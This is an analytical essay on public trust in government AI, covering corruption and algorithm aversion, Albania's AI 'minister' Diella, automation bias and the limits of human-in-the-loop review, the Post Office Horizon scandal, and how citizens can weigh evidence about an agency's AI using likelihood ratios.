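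### Does distrust of officials help or hurt their AI?

Corruption could lower trust in an agency's AI if people's distrust of the officials carries over to it, or make the AI more welcome as a substitute for those officials. Flanders and Nungsari could not separate these effects because their survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution. They cite evidence that trust in AI can be higher in many emerging economies than in rich ones. This is consistent with people seeing AI as a way to avoid bad officials, but emerging economies also differ from rich ones in many other ways.

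The clearest evidence that distrust of humans can lead people to trust machines comes from social media. Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, found that users who trusted other humans less tended to trust an AI content moderator's classifications more. In Penn State's summary, Sundar suggests that these users rely on a general idea of machines as accurate, objective and free of ideology. Experienced users of information technology tended to trust the AI less, because they thought machines miss the nuances of human language.

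Trust based on a rule of thumb about machines in general is blind, because it does not depend on how well the particular machine works. The study also measured distrust of people in general, not of whoever ran the AI. Someone who distrusts a tax office knows that the office controls its own software, so their distrust can more easily extend to the software.

Noah Castelo, a marketing researcher at the University of Alberta, stated the effect in the title of his paper, *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion*. *Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Because this preference is relative, it can shift towards the algorithm even while trust in the algorithm falls.

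Suppose a woman rates her trust in a permit office's officials at 60 out of 100 and her trust in its AI software at 50. When she learns that the officials take bribes, her trust in them drops to 40. Some of the distrust carries over to the software, and her trust in it drops to 42. She used to prefer the officials by 10 points and now prefers the software by 2. A researcher who asked her to choose between them would correctly find that corruption had made her more favorable to AI, while one who asked how much she trusted the AI would correctly find that her trust had fallen.

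Her preference matters if the office lets her choose between a person and a program, or if she votes on whether to automate the office. But if the program has refused her permit, she has to decide whether to appeal, and that depends on how much she trusts it. With her trust at 42 out of 100, she should probably at least ask for the reasons, even if she is glad to have avoided the officials.

People may also fear a human's betrayal more than a machine's mistake. Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having one's trust broken, beyond the dislike of the resulting loss. *Till Tech Do Us Part* finds that it deters people from taking advice from human experts but not from algorithmic ones. That could make software attractive to people whom officials have cheated, although losing a permit because of a faulty program does them the same practical harm as losing it to a corrupt official.

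Some people in a corrupt country have no reason to want an incorruptible office. A developer who can afford bribes, for example, gains from clerks who accept them. In experiments by Claudy and colleagues, most people chose a biased human when the bias favoured them. The title of a forthcoming paper by Liu, Häubl and Castelo suggests a similar pattern: *Consumers with Weaker Applications Are Less Receptive to Algorithmic Evaluation*. Support for automation should be strongest among people who have good applications and no money for bribes, if they believe the automated system will be free of corruption.

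### Where the bribe goes when the clerk has gone

Preferring a machine to a corrupt official is sensible if the corruption happened at the step the machine takes over. The doctor in the waiting room could sell a place in the queue because he decided who came next. If a program assigned places by time of arrival and nobody could alter the list, he would have nothing to sell. Much petty bribery similarly needs an official who meets the applicant in private and has some freedom over the outcome.

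U4's *Government by AI* (2025), from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, points out that people still supply such a system with its rules, data and purpose. Each gives someone who wants a favour another place to buy it. For building permits and public contracts, the openings could look like this:

| What people control | How somebody could corrupt it |
|---|---|
| The data | An inspector takes money to record a failed inspection as passed, and the model treats the record as true |
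| The rules | An official writes requirements for a contract that only one company can meet |
| The supplier | A company pays to win the contract for the software, then builds in an advantage for its friends |
| The overrides | A manager takes selected cases out of the system and decides them by hand |

All four can happen even if the model cannot be corrupted. In each case, the program could apply its instructions perfectly, and it would look impartial to a citizen who saw the result.

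Training data can also carry old corruption forward. A model that looks for suspicious contracts learns from past cases. U4 warns that if those include only cases that ended in prosecution, the model may miss kinds of corruption that nobody caught. And if a government used to prosecute its opponents and spare its friends, the model may learn to suspect companies that resemble the opponents' companies.

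Outsiders can exploit an honest system as well. U4 describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps companies apply for government contracts. A company could ask it what losing bidders did wrong and shape its bid around the answers. If the chatbot had access to court files or blacklists, the company might also learn a rival's secrets through careful questions. The government could cut off that access, but then the system would be worse at spotting companies with a bad record.

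Automation also changes how corruption is distributed. Suppose a permit office has ten clerks, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one program replaces them, and its settings are controlled by a single manager who also has a 10% chance of being corrupt, an applicant still faces a 10% risk of a corrupt decision-maker. But the office now has a 90% chance of being free of corruption and a 10% chance that every permit is for sale.

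That comparison is slightly too favorable to the program. A manager who controls all the permits is worth a much larger bribe than a clerk who controls a tenth of them, so 10% may be too low for him. With ten clerks, comparing a corrupt clerk's decisions with those of the nine honest ones may also expose the corruption. But a single program is easier to examine than ten people's private conversations, if it keeps records of every change and someone outside the manager's control reads those records.

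A person who prefers the machine because her local clerks take bribes is right only under fairly demanding conditions, and knowing that a computer made the decision does not show that they are met. The machine has to take over the decision the clerks were selling. The people who control its data, rules, supplier and overrides have to be more honest than the clerks or more closely watched. And the machine has to be accurate enough that its errors harm her less than the bribery did.

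### Albania's AI minister

Albania has announced that it will test this idea. In January 2025, e-Albania, the country's online portal for government services since 2013, gained a chatbot named Diella, the Albanian word for sun. Diella was later given a voice and then an avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Later that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. The promise was that tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, would no longer be open to corruption.

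Diella's title of minister went well beyond anything the system was publicly known to do. In October 2025, U4 wrote that it was still unclear how far Diella's powers extended and who would explain its decisions and answer for its mistakes. Ten months later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described the plan as a future one, in which Rama had said Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

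The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and hosts Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They have also charged two owners of technology companies. IntelliNews takes these details from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists.

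As of 16 August 2026, no court had found any of these allegations proven. Prosecutors were still investigating and had not indicted any of the accused. During the investigation, the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The development of Diella was not among the tenders under suspicion.

The charges raise doubts about the people who would choose Diella's data and rules, because AKSHI built and runs the system. They do not show that anyone has tampered with it. An Albanian who trusted Diella because a machine does not take bribes now has good reason to ask who can change its settings. If a court clears the officials, she will have less reason to worry, but she still will not know what the system does.

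In one of the suspected crimes, an honest evaluator might have helped little. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If three companies plan to bid €8 million, €9 million and €10 million for the same work, and somebody frightens off the two cheaper ones, an impartial program will examine the remaining bid, confirm that it meets every requirement, and award the contract at €10 million. To avoid that result, the program would need the missing bids or a complaint from a company that was not afraid to make one.

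The case may also increase perceived corruption while actual corruption falls. Albanians who read about wine boxes full of cash will probably think their government is more corrupt than they had thought. But if the accusations are true, the corruption already existed, and the prosecutors who charged the heads of a powerful agency have done more to reduce it than Diella is known to have done.

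## Automation bias and the promise of a human in the loop

Governments often respond to doubts about an AI system by promising a *human in the loop*, an official who reviews or approves the system's output before it takes effect. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against the risks of automated decisions. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to non-discrimination, accountability and even empathy.

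An official can correct a machine's error only after noticing it, and psychologists who study pilots have found since the 1990s that people often miss such errors.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

*Automation bias* covers two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a benefits officer might stop a payment because the software reports undeclared income, although the claimant's file shows that he declared it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer might overlook the claimant's right to a disability supplement because the software did not list it.

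Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a flight simulator experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitor that prompted them when something needed a response. The researchers told these students that the map and gauges were always right and that the monitor was sometimes wrong. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others.

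Students using an automated monitor missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Those using the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen.

Yet the monitor helped them overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the other students, because they did much better on the 88 events where it worked. If they had behaved the same way with a monitor that failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, this gain would have disappeared.

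Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some had orders to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures made a reliable difference. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84, but they missed as many unannounced events. A ministry that adds a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder may therefore prevent few errors.

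Professional pilots made similar mistakes in other simulations. Nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that such a message would not be enough on its own to justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. An official could likewise sincerely report a check she never made.

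### Telling bias from good sense

An official shows automation bias when she gives too little weight to evidence against a program's result that she had or could easily have found. Accepting a result that turns out to be wrong is not always bias. If a program is right in 95% of cases and nothing in the file contradicts its result, it is sensible for her to accept it, even though she will be wrong one time in twenty.

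Automation bias is hard to prove after the event. The AI Act names it as a danger for the people who oversee AI (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), but showing that an overseer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided. The paper gives the example of fairness in hiring, where a supplier may use a statistical measure while European courts have relied more on context and their own judgement. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same recommendation was fair.

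Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake to automation bias. Irlenbusch (2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 in *Human Trust in AI* and concludes that they challenge simple accounts of algorithm aversion. *Selective adherence* means following automated advice mainly when it fits one's own beliefs or stereotypes.

Suppose a program recommends fraud checks on 100 claimants, half of them immigrants. An officer with automation bias orders all 100 checks without opening the files. An officer averse to the program dismisses even the recommendations that the files support. A selective officer orders the checks on immigrants and looks for reasons to excuse everyone else. A manager who saw only the totals might consider the selective officer the most independent of the three because she often overrides the program.

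### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran the best-known test of these biases in public administration, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board, as ordinary citizens can in the Netherlands. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two.

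For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. By design, the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while one of her colleagues had the negative one. Participants who let the lowest-scoring teacher go were therefore following the score against the written evidence.

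| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and most of them overrode both. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often, a statistically significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias.

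That conclusion applies only to automation bias defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. The experiments would have missed a tendency to defer to both. They could also have missed a small effect. For the two groups of citizens combined, the results are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 15% for the algorithm, compared with 10.5% for the consultants. Participants also could not make omission errors, because the task had no hidden problem to overlook.

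It is also unclear which choice was correct. A participant who believed the score was 95% accurate had a fairly good reason to follow it, so some who overrode the algorithm may have been too confident in the written evaluation.

The conditions also favoured careful thought. Participants compared three teachers in one table, with the contrary evidence beside the score. Skitka's students had to look for such evidence in another part of the screen while steering, and a caseworker might have to read forty pages to find it.

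In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis included only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants). The table shows how many participants let that teacher go.

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
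|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, an algorithm and consultants, 12.3% of citizens followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc present this as selective adherence that persists when an algorithm gives the advice, but the evidence for that is thin. About 47 people let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go and about 35 the Dutch teacher, a difference that is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. Nearly all of the difference comes from people who thought consultants had produced the score. With the algorithm, the gap was one percentage point. However, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in bias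 between the two sources, so the experiment does not prove that algorithms reduce it either.

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They took the survey shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination and to bad algorithms. That is plausible, but officials may also have wanted to look unprejudiced to a panel linked to the government. Nobody had given civil servants the same test before the scandal, so the experiment can't separate these explanations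 or show how long any alertness lasted.

### Professionals, effort and fluent machines

Later studies help explain why some experiments find strong deference and others find hardly any. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own field, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

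The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Public officials know their job, like the experts, but a heavy caseload can discourage them from making corrections, as the extra work did in this experiment.

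Training or selection can reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people from West Point, the US Army's academy, on identification tasks in which the AI sometimes gave wrong recommendations. The West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following a wrong recommendation, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier performance and views of AI. The estimate is imprecise, and it doesn't show whether the academy taught people to be careful or admitted people who already were.

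Better software can make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, cites earlier evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments with professionals, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. A third decided alone, a third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.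 The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behavior as algorithm aversion.

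The discriminatory generic AI still affected who got chosen. People who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of cases. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

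Real bail decisions in Kentucky show both kinds of influence. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, judges released more defendants before trial after the state required them to consider risk scores in 2011, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Judges' prejudices also persisted, as they were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports another analysis of Kentucky, which found that in marginal cases a lenient recommendation made lenient bail about 50% more likely.

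Language models may make the problem worse, because they explain their answers in fluent prose. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such explanations make advice seem more credible, and that people skip checks most readily when they are under mental strain. Summaries create a particular risk of omission errors. A social worker who reads a model's summary of a woman's care notes can't see what it left out without reading the notes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

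### What a reviewer adds and takes away

A reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose an AI administrator makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions.

| | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 5,000 |
| Errors that the reviewer corrects (30% of 5,000) | −1,500 |
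| Correct decisions that the reviewer spoils (1% of 95,000) | +950 |
| Wrong after review | 4,450 |

The review removes 550 errors, or 11% of the total. That is worth having, but a citizen who reads that an official checks every decision would probably expect more. The gain would also disappear if the reviewer wrongly changed 1.6% of the correct decisions instead of 1%, leaving slightly more errors than with no review.

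More generally, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong before review, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If 5% of decisions are wrong before review, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one.

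This becomes harder as the software improves. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 300 errors and creates 990, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,690. A reviewer who reduces errors in a mediocre system can therefore increase them in a good one, even if she is no less attentive. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and tend to make its results less accurate where it outperforms human experts.

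The net figure of 550 doesn't measure how serious the errors are or whom they affect. If most of the 1,500 corrections restore payments to families, and most of the 950 mistakes let someone keep €20 too much, the figure greatly understates the good the review does. But suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 errors concern immigrants. A reviewer who corrects 10% of those and 35% of the others still corrects 1,500 overall, but an error concerning an immigrant is less than a third as likely to be corrected as any other.

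### When oversight excuses a bad system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green makes two objections to such policies.

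He argues that most people can't do the job because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning can increase their trust in wrong advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The task is also odd, since an agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes.

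Green's other objection is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt systems that nobody should use. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and when it does, all the court's original worries about error and bias apply.

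Human oversight can also shift blame from the officials who choose a system to the staff who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had handled the case badly, but the chief had chosen to give detectives the tool.

The evidence on human ability is less one-sided now than when Green wrote in 2021, because some experts do well on familiar tasks. His own article mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. His examples show officials using human review to defend doubtful systems, but nobody knows how many of those systems governments would have rejected without it. The claim does not depend entirely on reviewers being bad, however,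 since even a very competent reviewer of facial recognition would be helping the police watch people who may have a right to be left alone.

Defenders of oversight can reply that most agencies have never properly tried it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several known improvements. Officials can record their own judgement before seeing the machine's output, and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Managers can limit caseloads and check a sample of the cases in which the official's decision matched the machine's output. Green also accepts that asking officials for a preliminary decision first can help.

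Time may matter most, and agencies can use it better. Two full-time officials together have roughly 3,300 working hours a year, enough to spend two minutes on each of the example's 100,000 decisions or 20 minutes on each of 10,000. Suppose the agency can pick out 10,000 doubtful cases that contain half of the errors, and that the extra time lets the officials correct 60% of the errors they see. If they still wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, they will fix 1,500 errors and create 75, leaving 3,575 wrong decisions instead of 4,450 for the same salaries. A law that requires a person to check every case would forbid this approach, because the other 90,000 decisions would take effect without human review.

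Reviewers also need authority and information. The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for designing oversight in which an organisation records the system's inputs, its risks and how much it does alone. In the paper's hiring example, the AI rates job applicants from 0 to 100 based on videos. An overseer who received only the rating could hardly notice that the software had misunderstood someone's accent.

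Some officials may follow an algorithm because they fear being blamed if they override it and something goes wrong. Ozer and colleagues tested this by having about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. People blamed the judge slightly more if he had followed an algorithm than if he had decided alone, and also slightly more if he had gone against one. Neither difference was significant in a follow-up study. Judges who expect an algorithm to protect them from public anger are probably mistaken, though an official's manager may be less forgiving of an override than the public is.

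Green proposes requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses the system. This fits well with the defenders' reply. An agency could mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. If the reviewers do badly, the agency can give them more time or training and test them again. If they still do badly, it cannot honestly call their review a safeguard.

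### Why a human reassures people

Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment on the use of AI to draw up nursing care plans in Japan. She concluded in her 2021 paper that assuring people that humans are still in the decision loop is important for public trust.

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2023), by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach, compared different amounts of human involvement in decisions. Participants read about predictive policing, school admissions or the placement of refugees. Either a person or a machine decided alone, or a machine's prediction was combined with a lot of human involvement or a little. People considered a machine's prediction with a lot of human involvement the fairest arrangement, and a decision by the machine alone the least fair. The ranking was similar in all three settings, although people thought human decisions less fair in policing than elsewhere.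 Differences in how accurate people expected the procedures to be partly explained their judgments.

The kind of task also matters. Biały and colleagues describe research in which people judged algorithms and humans about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but judged algorithms less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. So a government may gain little trust by adding a human to a residence-record service, but much more by adding one to decisions about care.

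People have sensible reasons for these preferences. A human might notice unusual circumstances, explain the decision or listen to an objection. According to In-Mind, people also like to feel that someone is accountable, and even a purely symbolic human role can make an AI process seem more familiar.

But participants in these experiments reacted to a description of human review. A citizen who reads "an official reviews every decision" in a letter gets the same reassurance whether the official spends 20 minutes on her file or approves it unread. In the arithmetic above, her trust is the same whether the reviewer corrects 30% of errors or none. Trust based only on the announcement is therefore blind, though she could reasonably trust the service more if she learned how much time reviewers have and how many planted errors they catch.

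### When the person affected defers too

A citizen can make the same mistakes as an official, but unlike the official, she bears the losses herself. She makes a commission error if she accepts a computed refusal even though her payslips prove it wrong, and an omission error if she never claims a supplement because the benefits calculator did not list it.

People may rarely appeal for reasons other than deference to computers. Most decisions may be correct, and Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to use a right to human review, and that a remedy can arrive after the damage. To isolate deference, a researcher could send people real decisions with the same reasons and appeal instructions, and randomly vary whether the letter attributes the calculation to a computer or an official. If people appealed wrong decisions less often when the letter named a computer, that would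 show that they trust the computer too much.

The promise of a human reviewer could also discourage appeals, since people may think that someone has already checked. Suppose that without review, 20% of the people who receive one of the 5,000 wrong decisions appeal, and all of them win. That leaves 4,000 wrong decisions. With review, there are only 4,450 wrong decisions before appeals, but if the reassurance cuts the share who appeal to 10%, 4,005 remain. The review would then make people feel safer without reducing the number of wrong decisions that stand. These rates are invented, but an agency that advertises human review should check whether doing so reduces appeals.

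In the British Post Office scandal, the people affected, the institution and the courts all trusted a computer system too much for years. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was not AI, and its faults could make it look as if money was missing. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible for such shortfalls. Many paid from their own savings, and some came to believe they must have made a mistake. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon's figures, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office had brought itself.

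Automation bias only partly explains the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and had not disclosed problems with it to the people it was prosecuting. In doing so, the Post Office was protecting itself, whatever its staff believed about computers.

Courts deferred to computers partly because of the law. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults. Judges often had only the word of the accused against Horizon's figures, so they could follow the rules of evidence and still convict an innocent person.

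Each branch operator saw only the accounts of one branch and could seldom tell a software fault from a clerical mistake or an assistant's dishonesty. The High Court examined the Horizon system itself only after 555 operators sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the court ruled that Horizon's faults could have caused the shortfalls.

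## What a citizen can learn from their own case and from official assurances

Most people know only what an AI administrator did in their own case and what the agency has told the public, much as a single branch operator did with Horizon. Either can help them judge the service if it is an *informative sign*, meaning something a citizen can observe that is more likely when a service is trustworthy than when it is not.

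### How much a sign is worth

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the service is good divided by the probability of seeing it if the service is bad. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the service is good, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is bad. A sign with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, even if it feels reassuring.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a service is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad, so a probability of 75% gives odds of 3. The rule is:

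odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman applies to a benefits office that wrongly decides either 2% of cases or 10%. She has no idea which, so she starts with even odds, or 1 to 1, that the error rate is 2%. The first decision she receives is correct. The chance of that was 98% if the error rate is 2% and 90% if it is 10%, so multiplying her odds by 0.98/0.90 raises them to about 1.09 to 1, a probability of 52%.

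| What she sees | Chance at the better office | Chance at the worse office | Likelihood ratio | Probability that hers is the better office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct decision | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% |
| Ten correct decisions | 82% | 35% | 2.34 | 70% |
| One wrong decision that she recognises | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 17% |
| A statement that both offices would issue | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

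A correct decision is weak evidence of an office's quality, because even the worse office gets nine cases in ten right. An error is much stronger evidence, and a citizen would need 19 correct decisions to offset it. Someone who loses trust in an office faster than she gains it is therefore not necessarily being unfair.

The 70% figure is also somewhat too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that each decision is an independent test. A program that calculates a payment from the same facts every month will repeat its answer, so ten monthly payments may provide little more evidence than one.

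People also start with different views, so they can reason correctly from their own cases and still disagree. In a 2024 survey that the OECD reports, 40% thought that using AI to process applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. Someone who is 90% sure that theirs is the better office should still be 64% sure after one recognised error, while someone who starts at 10% should reach only 21% after ten correct decisions.

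### When she cannot tell whether the decision was right

The table's figures apply only if she notices every error, but claimants often can't, as with the unlawful cancellations in Australia. If the woman would recognise only one error in ten, ten decisions without a recognised error raise her probability to 52% instead of 70%. Such a run is almost equally likely at both offices, because she would miss most errors at the worse one.

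She may also suspect errors that are not there. Suppose she notices every real error but also mistakes 5% of correct decisions for wrong ones. She would suspect an error in 6.9% of cases at the better office and 14.5% at the worse one. One suspected error should lower her probability that her office is the better one to 32%, while an error she is sure of should lower it to 17%.

People who can't judge a decision on its merits tend to judge the process by whether they won, but winning is very weak evidence that the process is reliable. Suppose 70% of applicants are entitled to a benefit, and an applicant thinks her case is equally likely to have gone to an office that gets 2% of cases wrong or one that gets 10% wrong. If each office is wrong equally often about people who are entitled and people who aren't, the better office approves 69.2% of applications and the worse one 66%. An approval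 should then raise her probability that she dealt with the better office from 50% to 51%, and a refusal should lower it to 48%. If the worse office's mistakes were mostly payments to people who weren't entitled, an approval would be slight evidence that she dealt with the worse office.

### When the errors fall on somebody else

An office that decides 2% of cases wrongly overall might have an error rate of 1% for 95 people in every 100 and 21% for the other five. More than half of its errors would then affect those five. They would be about twice as likely to get a wrong decision there as at an office that gets 10% of everyone's cases wrong, even though the second office is worse overall.

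Someone in the majority has a 90% chance of receiving ten correct decisions in a row from this office, while someone in the minority has a 9% chance. Members of the majority could talk to one another for years without discovering the problem. They are slightly more likely to get a correct decision here, where 99% of their decisions are correct, than at an office that spreads its 2% of errors evenly. Members of the minority are more than ten times as likely to get a wrong decision here as they would be at that other office.

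So the people with the best evidence of unequal treatment are the few who suffer it, and others may misunderstand them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people chose between a slower decision by an official and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. The researchers asked some benefit recipients and some non-recipients to answer as a member of the other group would. Recipients understood the non-recipients' point of view better than non-recipients understood theirs, even when the researchers paid people for accurate guesses.

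Claimants can learn more about the overall error rate by pooling their experience. If 100 claimants chosen at random each had one decision carefully checked, and the checks found two errors, the probability that theirs was the better office would be over 99%. But only about five of the 100 would belong to the minority, and they would have about one error between them, far too few to reveal a pattern. Detecting a pattern would require a much larger sample, or an auditor who looks at the minority's cases separately.

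### Assurances that any agency could give

The absence of a routine assurance can be more informative than its presence. An ethics statement takes little effort to write, and a bad agency has at least as much reason to publish one as a good agency. Suppose 95% of good agencies and 90% of bad ones have published principles for their use of AI. Reading the principles should raise the woman's probability that her agency is good from 50% to 51%. Finding that it has none should lower that probability to 33%, because bad agencies are twice as likely to lack them.

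The Belgian researchers Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested assurances of this kind in two survey experiments, reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. All participants read about three imaginary federal projects, one to detect damaged roads, one to predict tax fraud and one to follow crowds through their phones. They also read that experts had raised questions about privacy, and that it was not always clear why a program reached a decision.

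Some participants in the first experiment then read that the government had hired independent data lawyers to supervise the projects. Others also read that the AI's decisions must always be completely explainable and serve citizens' interests. In the second experiment, the assurances included human review, checks for discrimination, and a tamper-proof record of everyone who tried to access the data.

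None of this made much difference. The information about fairness and data security seemed to have a small positive effect in the second experiment, but the result was not robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their trust far better, and those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less.

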